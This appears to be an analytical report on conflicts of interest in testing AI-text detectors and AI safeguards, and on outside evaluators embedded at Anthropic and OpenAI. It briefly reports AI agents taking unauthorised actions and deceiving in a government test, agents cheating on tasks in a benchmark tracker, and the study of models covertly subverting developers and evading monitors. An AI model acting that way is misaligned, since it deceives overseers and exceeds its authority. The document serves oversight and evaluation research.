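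Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, got 86% of 588 AI-generated samples past it. The tester had first looked for weaknesses and then built the set to exploit them, so 86% isn't a typical miss rate. He was fairly impressed with Pangram's resistance overall, but worried that people treat its verdicts as final. Pangram sells only detection, and its advertised accuracy is much higher than its accuracy on difficult text.

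### Does a detector-only company profit from alarm?

A company that sells only detection can still gain from making people worry about AI writing. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Tim Requarth, 2026) accuses Pangram of this. Four Pangram employees helped write a University of Maryland study that used the company's detector to estimate that 9% of US newspaper articles contained AI-generated text, and the study received national coverage. Spero, Pangram's chief executive, urged publishers to adopt strict AI policies and posted the detector's results for named journalists. Publishers might then buy Pangram to screen submissions, and anxious writers might buy it to check their own work.

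Requarth contrasted these posts with a 2024 technical report that Spero co-wrote, which strongly discouraged using the detector as the only judge of academic integrity. He also cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's calculation that if the detector wrongly flags 1 text in 10,000 and each student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years, 5 to 10% of students will be falsely accused at least once. This assumes that teachers scan everything and that errors are spread randomly among students. If a few students' writing styles caused most of the errors, fewer students would face accusations, but some would face several.

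Spero and Requarth argued on social media after the article appeared. Requarth then reviewed the research again, interviewed independent computer scientists and published a correction on 17 April 2026. He accepted that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even in short passages, and withdrew his view that detection was useful only for studying large groups. He was still sceptical of applying company-reported error rates to real-world use, and still objected to Spero's public accusations.

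In the article, Requarth quotes Spero's argument that Pangram detects "signals much deeper than surface-level style". Pangram defends its accuracy on its website by citing outside evaluations, including one from the University of Maryland. Some of these sources are not fully independent, since Maryland researchers and Pangram employees worked together on the newspaper study. More importantly, accuracy doesn't address the charge about incentives, because even a perfect detector would sell better in a panic. Requarth says he can't tell whether Spero is sincerely campaigning against AI writing or running a publicity campaign.

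### Do sellers of both have weaker detectors?

The broadest side-by-side comparison comes from GPTZero, which has a stake in the result. Adam and Cui's *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, dated February 2026, compares GPTZero with four competitors. Superhuman agreed to buy GPTZero four months later. The plain texts included 1,000 human and 1,000 AI examples each of academic peer reviews, creative writing, essays and product reviews. A separate set of 1,000 AI texts had been paraphrased or run through one of more than 12 humanizers.

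| Detector | Company also offered rewriting? | Human text flagged | Plain AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | No | 0.08% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| Pangram | No | 0.10% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Originality.ai | Yes | 1.88% | 93.1% | 57.3% |
| QuillBot | Yes | 0.63% | 44.8% | 11.8% |
| Grammarly | Yes | 0.08% | 76.5% | 11.2% |

On humanized text, the two companies that sell only detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, beat all three that also sell humanizers. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because a random ranking would put those two on top one time in ten. GPTZero also ran the test, chose the texts and had trained its detector to resist humanizers. Without GPTZero, the only evidence is that Pangram came first of four, which would happen by chance one time in four.

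Grammarly and QuillBot were well behind even on text that hadn't been humanized, which suggests a simpler explanation than a conflict of interest. Both are mainly writing assistants, so they may have put less effort into detection. A cautious cut-off doesn't fully explain Grammarly's result, because GPTZero flagged the same share of human text and caught far more AI text.

Catch rates fell more on humanized text for the companies that sell both detectors and humanizers. Grammarly's catch rate on humanized text was 15% of its rate on plain AI text, and QuillBot's was 26%. The figures for Originality.ai, Pangram and GPTZero were 62%, 71% and 92%. This is roughly what the economic model predicts for a company that neglects robustness to protect its humanizer. But a detector that is weak on plain AI text may also be the easiest to fool, and the humanized and plain sets contained different kinds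 of writing.

Other tests had mixed results. Originality.ai did much better than GPTZero on StealthGPT's output in the Chicago study, but somewhat worse on imitated styles in Epoch AI's. Grammarly ranked first on RAID but did poorly in GPTZero's comparison. RAID allows a fairly high false positive rate and uses older AI models, which could explain much of the difference, or Grammarly may have submitted a stronger version than the one GPTZero tested.

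Grammarly did even worse in a test by Pangram. *Grammarly AI Detector Review 2026* reports that Grammarly's detector missed all nine AI samples, and calls the test independent even though Pangram competes with Grammarly. If the detector caught 76.5% of AI text, as in GPTZero's test, it would miss nine samples in a row only about twice in a million attempts. GPTZero and Pangram must have used very different samples or different versions of the detector. Spero (2026), in *Which AI Detector Is Most Accurate?*, ranks Pangram first in his own comparison of 30 tools.

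None of these tests measured how well a seller's detector catches text rewritten by the same seller's humanizer. The closest evidence is Barker's impression that Grammarly's detector caught its humanizer's rewrites fairly reliably, and Originality.ai's claim that its detector catches its own humanizer's rewrites. Pangram warned in a blog post that most humanizers come with their own detectors, which reassure users by showing that the rewritten text now passes. That would be the clearest form of the conflict. But Pangram benefits from making this claim, and it needs to be tested for each tool.

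Pangram also says it catches 100% of text rewritten by Grammarly and QuillBot and 99% of text rewritten by Scribbr. If so, these companies' rewriting tools do little to help text evade a strong detector, which is consistent with Grammarly's and QuillBot's statements that they don't design the tools for that purpose. The companies would also make fewer sales to people trying to evade detection, and so have less reason to weaken their own detectors.

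Grammarly's and QuillBot's detectors are therefore probably weaker than those of the leading detector-only companies, although the evidence comes mostly from competitors. Originality.ai's detector is not consistently weaker. The tests don't show that selling a humanizer caused any of the differences.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would need more companies and a tester that sells neither detectors nor humanizers. With four companies that sell both and four that sell only detectors, the first four would all rank below the other four by chance only once in 70 times. The sample should also include companies, such as plagiarism checkers, that offer detection as a sideline but sell no humanizer. If their detectors were as weak as Grammarly's, lack of focus would explain the weakness better than a conflict of interest.

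The tester should buy each detector as an ordinary customer would, record its version and the date, and set the cut-offs so that every detector has the same false positive rate. The tester should also report results at the default cut-offs, since few schools change them. The test texts should include recent student writing and output from many humanizers, including each seller's own.

The most informative test would be whether a detector does unusually badly on its owner's humanizer. Suppose a company's detector misses 50% of text from its own humanizer and 20% of text from other companies' tools, a gap of 30 points. If independent detectors miss 45% and 15% of the same texts, their gap is also 30 points, and the humanizer's text is harder for all of them to detect. If the independent detectors miss 25% and 15%, their gap is only 10 points, and the difficulty of the text doesn't account for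 the other 20 points of the company's gap.

Such a test would need a fairly large sample because it combines four miss rates, each with its own random error. With about 180 essays per rate, chance alone could easily produce a 6-point difference between the two gaps. About 700 essays per rate would halve that, enough to detect a 10-point effect fairly reliably.

Outside testers may find it harder to get access to detectors than to get essays. Adam and Cui say that Turnitin, a detector widely used in universities, is available only to educators, and that Copyleaks, another detector company, blocked GPTZero's account on the grounds that its evaluations broke the terms of service. A university could test Turnitin under its own licence, but an outside tester would need permission from some of the companies it wanted to compare.

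## AI developers' safeguards: their own results against outside results

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Outsiders can check some of these results, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. When an outside result is worse than the developer's, the developer may have slanted its own test, its testers may have been less skilled or tried less hard, or the two tests may have measured different things.

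### How results reach the public

Developers publish most of their results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its safeguards and the tests it went through. In a risk report, a developer argues for a conclusion about how dangerous several models are, sometimes including unreleased ones. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed that developers publish a system card with every major release and a risk report at least every six months.

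Outside results often reach the public through the same documents as developers' own results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company summarises outside tests in its system cards and reviews anything longer that an evaluator wants to publish. Excerpts from its contracts show that evaluators need written approval before publishing and must keep confidential whatever they discover by using an unreleased model. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Under these terms, a paid evaluator still receives its fee if its results are unfavourable, unlike the rating agency in Bolton and colleagues' model, but it may still hope for more work.

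Sometimes outsiders review a developer's method instead of testing the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to review the test because few organisations had the equipment to repeat it. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can expose a weak method, but it gives less assurance about the results than an outside test would.

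METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. METR, which was not paid for the work, wrote the first draft of the summary in the system card. Anthropic had a chance to edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

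### What the developer decides

A developer that tests its own safeguards chooses which attacks to try, how much effort to put into them, which version of the model to test, what result would count as alarming, and what to publish. Each choice can change the conclusion without anyone falsifying a figure.

The choice of attacks matters because a developer may already have trained its model to resist the ones its staff know. Researchers who tested published defences with adaptive attacks have often found them far less effective than their authors had reported.

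The effort testers put in affects the results of ability tests as well as safeguard tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on software tasks that took longer than tens of minutes. Anthropic's system card included no results from very expensive set-ups, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR thought a more elaborate set-up might make the model reliable on many hour-long tasks, though it did not think this would make the model dangerous.

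What a test measures depends on which version of the model is tested. OpenAI gives some evaluators a version with fewer safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A high score on that version shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how well the public version is protected. The period a report covers also matters. Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, but it covers events only up to 15 July.

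Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the first change acceptable. He worried that the second threshold now considered only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, and left out other ways it might help people develop these weapons. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will rewrite the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. But he expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous, even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

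Developers sometimes publish embarrassing results. Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons, but between May 2025 and April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's own risk report for this. The filters' attack success rate would not have revealed the problem, because it only measures how well they stop attacks when they are switched on.

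The disclosure is evidence against the idea that developers publish only flattering results. It doesn't rule out selective reporting, because outsiders don't know what else a developer found. Mowshowitz thought more highly of Anthropic after reading the report, on the assumption that the company had not silently left out its worst findings.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the protections around their models, so the tests mainly measured what the models had learned during training to refuse, not the full set of safeguards an attacker would face.

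In one test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was, and OpenAI reported the average for the worst tenth. This measure is strict, because a model that completely resisted 18 of 20 attempts and completely failed the other two would score 90% on an ordinary average but zero on the worst tenth.

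The Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the errors by hand and concluded that most of the difference came from the grader, which tended to mark a tactful redirection as a failure. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the rest, and grader errors did not explain their results.

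Other tests produced a mixed picture:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 scored 100% |
| Obeying the operator's instructions when the user's conflict with them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Answering factual questions without inventing facts | Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but invented more |
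| Avoiding deceptive scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic also found that o3 behaved well. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned, meaning one that pursued harmful aims of its own. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its finding is better evidence that o3 behaves well than the same finding from OpenAI would be.

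A rival has its own conflict of interest, however, because it gains customers if the other company's model looks unsafe. In this exercise, each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Both may also have wanted to show that the industry could examine itself while governments were considering whether to require independent tests.

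OpenAI's report shows little sign of hostility. OpenAI credited Claude where it did better, and when OpenAI's staff reviewed the errors, a gap that had favoured OpenAI shrank. But OpenAI also used Anthropic's findings to promote its own newer model, GPT-5, which it said had already improved on several of the weaknesses.

Differences in the tests better explain some of the gaps. OpenAI wrote the prompts for the test of conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in its own models, then gave the same prompts to Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that this would favour Claude, which might have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. The grader may have favoured OpenAI's models, if OpenAI developed it on their style of refusal. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's.

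### Anthropic's public wording and its private estimate

METR's examination of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a closer comparison because METR saw the evidence behind Anthropic's claims, including one about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of more capable AI, safeguards and outside oversight may not keep up.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a developer reaches the threshold when its models are improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

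In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

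METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The public and private statements are consistent. If a company's best estimate is 1.95 and it sees a 60% chance that the true figure is lower, it sees a 40% chance that the figure is higher, and perhaps a one-in-three chance that it is above two. The company could honestly say that it doesn't believe it has reached two. But a reader probably wouldn't guess that the odds were so close, and would want to know because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

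Skill and effort don't explain much of this gap, since METR was working from Anthropic's own figures. Part of it comes from the difference between asking whether the threshold has probably been crossed and asking whether it might have been. The rest looks more like slanted reporting, because Anthropic left a doubt out of the public version that would have made it less reassuring. The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic intended to mislead, since it gave METR the private version and would have expected METR to compare the two.

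Anthropic's public position changed soon afterwards. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, personally thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. She based this partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study covers a later period than the August report, so it can't establish that Anthropic was wrong about July.

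### Agreement on the conclusion, objections to the evidence

METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports too, and its objections varied much more than its verdicts.

| Anthropic's report | METR's verdict on the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | The models might act on bad aims without revealing them in their written reasoning |
| February 2026, on automated research | Very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
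| August 2026, on automated research | Low | The models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold |

The objection in the middle row was the most serious. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model that had a small sample and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

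Either a biased company or a hurried one might produce a survey like that. The miscounted answer probably favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but one mistake isn't enough to tell whether bias or haste was the cause. In either case, a developer can reach the right conclusion from evidence that doesn't support it, and may reach the wrong one about its next model.

Comparing only the final documents can also make a developer and its reviewer seem to have agreed more than they did. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. Such revisions are a benefit of outside review, but a reader who saw only the final documents would underestimate them. For the February 2026 report, METR published both versions of its review and recommended the original.

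Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review for METR but redacted nothing, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from very low to low in the section they reviewed, which is another sign that self-evaluation doesn't always produce the most flattering answer.

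### The dispute over testing time for o3

An outside test can also be too reassuring if the evaluator has too little time. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple set-ups, and that it expected more effort would have produced stronger performance. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had once taken months.

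OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the newspaper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. As OpenAI argued, more automated testing could justify some of the shorter schedule, but it would not help an outside evaluator that had not yet built tests for the new model.

METR's complaint concerned o3's abilities more than its safeguards, but a tester who runs out of time will report both fewer dangerous abilities and fewer successful attacks. If the developer's and the outsider's results agree after a week's testing, both may simply reflect the lack of time. This can happen without bias on either side, though a developer eager to release its model has a reason to set a short deadline.

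### Government tests

Government evaluators don't need the developer's money, and some have spent much longer attacking safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the work was getting harder. Experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

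This measure captures something that an attack success rate doesn't. A developer might correctly report that its safeguards stop 99% of a fixed set of attempts, while the Institute correctly reports that an expert defeated them in a day. The developer's figure is more relevant to a casual user who tries once or twice, and the Institute's to a determined opponent who needs only one method that works. The gap may still reveal a bias if the developer's public statements suggest that the 99% figure also applies to determined opponents.

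The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also examined safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The AI Security Institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the same product's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's own staff had tested the product too, so the outside testers evidently contributed skill or time that the company had not. But the public learned of these findings largely from OpenAI, after it had made fixes.

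In a less favorable result published the same month, CAISI found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is a US agency and may want American products to do better, so an evaluator can have a conflict of interest even without taking developers' money. Small choices in grading or sampling can't explain a gap this large, although a different attack could have produced a different gap.

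More recent government work has also examined how AI agents behave when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. This finding is serious, but it can't confirm or refute a developer's claim that its filters withstand hostile users.

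### Gray Swan and the sale of attack and defence

Some outside testers sell protection against the weaknesses they find. Gray Swan, an American security startup, sells automated attack testing and a filter that companies can place around an AI model. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models.

Unlike a company that sells both an AI detector and a humanizer, Gray Swan doesn't sell a way past other people's safeguards. It still profits from alarm, because a business that sees how often a model fails may buy a filter. Pangram may profit in a similar way when it publicises AI writing. But Gray Swan also has a reason not to offend AI developers, since they are potential customers for attack testing.

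Gray Swan also has a personal connection to OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In the tracker's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's models took the first four places. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The connection is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, whose models may simply cheat less.

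Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* promises to publish every result, which would prevent the company from hiding unflattering ones. But outsiders would have difficulty checking the results, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, and others can't repeat the test without them. Gray Swan could let an independent group rerun a sample of the items under a confidentiality agreement.

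The tracker's safeguard score for chemical misuse is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A company choosing between the models would also need to know how often repeated attempts succeed. It can't calculate that from the single-attempt rates, because an attack that fails once will often fail again.

### Telling the explanations apart

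An outside tester with enough access can work out how much each difference between two tests contributes to the gap in their results. Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 2% and an outside tester reports 20%. The tester first repeats the developer's test and also gets 2%, so the developer did not invent its figure.

Next, the tester uses the developer's grader on its own stored responses, and the rate falls from 20% to 15%. Those 5 points come from different definitions of success. The developer made one attempt per goal, while the tester made 50. Counting only the tester's first attempts lowers the rate to 5%, so the extra attempts account for another 10 points. The remaining 3 points come from the tester's better choice of attacks. Taking the steps in another order would divide the points somewhat differently.

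Bias isn't listed as a separate share of the gap, because it would work through these choices. The developer may have made only one attempt because its staff were busy, because it cared mostly about casual users, or because it expected one attempt to produce a lower number. No one can tell which from a single gap. A long series of choices that nearly all favor the developer would be more suspicious, especially if it made them after seeing the results. A developer could address that suspicion by settling on the attacks, the number of attempts and the grading rules and giving them to an outsider before testing began.

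## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, where they can see how it chooses its tests and which results it leaves out of a system card. The evaluators rely on the companies for access, and the companies have kept some control over what the evaluators publish, so the agreements show how much freedom a dependent evaluator gets in practice.

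On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He asked every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted by the blogger SE Gyges, 2026, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

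Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, argued for such access later that month. Outside evaluators had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. But developers use their models internally long before then, and a misaligned model could do serious harm at that stage. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it stood to gain if companies accepted this argument.

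### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (Syzov, 2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the removed information.

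Until the October announcement, METR had worked under much tighter terms, which let Anthropic edit or veto some of what METR published. Those terms still applied to the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days after the announcement, because they had started it earlier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators can easily avoid owning shares, but they can hardly avoid operational dependence while they work with the company's laptops and tools.

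OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate project:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
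- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The two companies' terms differ on most points that affect an evaluator's independence.

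| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | A separate project for each evaluator, agreed with OpenAI |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
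| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential or non-public information |
| Holding up publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares and not depend on Anthropic | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff |

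A cooling-off period is usually a wait before someone can move between an evaluating organization and the company it evaluates. Without one, an evaluator hoping for a job at OpenAI would have a reason to judge the company leniently. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and experiments by Cain and colleagues suggest that readers often don't discount for it enough.

### Who decides what evaluators examine

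OpenAI chose the largest training run for METR to assess. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The choice of run is demanding, since a company that wanted an easy verdict would probably have offered a smaller one that was better understood. But METR won't find problems that occurred only in other runs, and a good result would be little evidence that those runs were free of problems.

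Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because readers may wonder what it was protecting. Apollo's reports will similarly list the questions that it couldn't assess. Both promises make it harder to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, though neither gets the evaluator into a system that OpenAI wants to keep closed.

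OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. Any company would want to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but OpenAI has the largest interest in the outcome and is also judging whether the evaluators' interests are acceptable. It could reject a critic on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was genuine. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this.

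If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce can therefore bypass a manager who is defending their own team's work, but OpenAI or the foundation still makes the final decision.

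### Findings about unreleased models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive all of Transluce's findings, but Transluce has agreed to publish only those about released models.

Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught 95 of 100 deceptive acts by a released model but only 60 of 100 by an internal one. Its public report would include only the first result. That result would be accurate, but readers would probably assume that OpenAI's tests work about as well on its newest models. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so a careful reader might learn that something was missing, but not how poorly the tests did on the internal model.

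The restriction matters because Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks arise during internal use. OpenAI has reasons to want the restriction, since results about an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities to competitors. A delay until release would protect that information for a limited time, but the terms Transluce describes set no date after which it may publish. If OpenAI never releases a model, the public may never see what Transluce found.

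Apollo plans one report on whether training rewards subversion. A second would cover OpenAI's evaluations, OpenAI's internal use of models, and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

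Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permission to discuss such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for evaluators.

### What employees tell evaluators

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversations. An engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a team dropped a test after getting a bad result. Records may not show either event, and a tester working outside the company would have no one to ask.

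Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish that. If it had no access to those records, it would ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

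This rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees misremember things, exaggerate, or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But the rule is most restrictive where other evidence is hardest to find, such as for unwritten decisions. It also gives employees less reason to raise problems with an evaluator, because their managers may have to approve the account before anyone outside the company reads it.

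METR's work at Anthropic shows what the rule could keep out of a report. METR wrote that Anthropic researchers had described significant "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. This judgment came from people who work with the models every day, and it might be difficult to establish from records. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, the evaluator would have needed either the company's confirmation or other evidence to include such a statement.

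### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the first substantial result from an evaluator with this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented.

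METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR was quite uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

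One of the main pieces of published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

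METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The team disagreed somewhat, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* attributes the main estimate to most of the staff involved.

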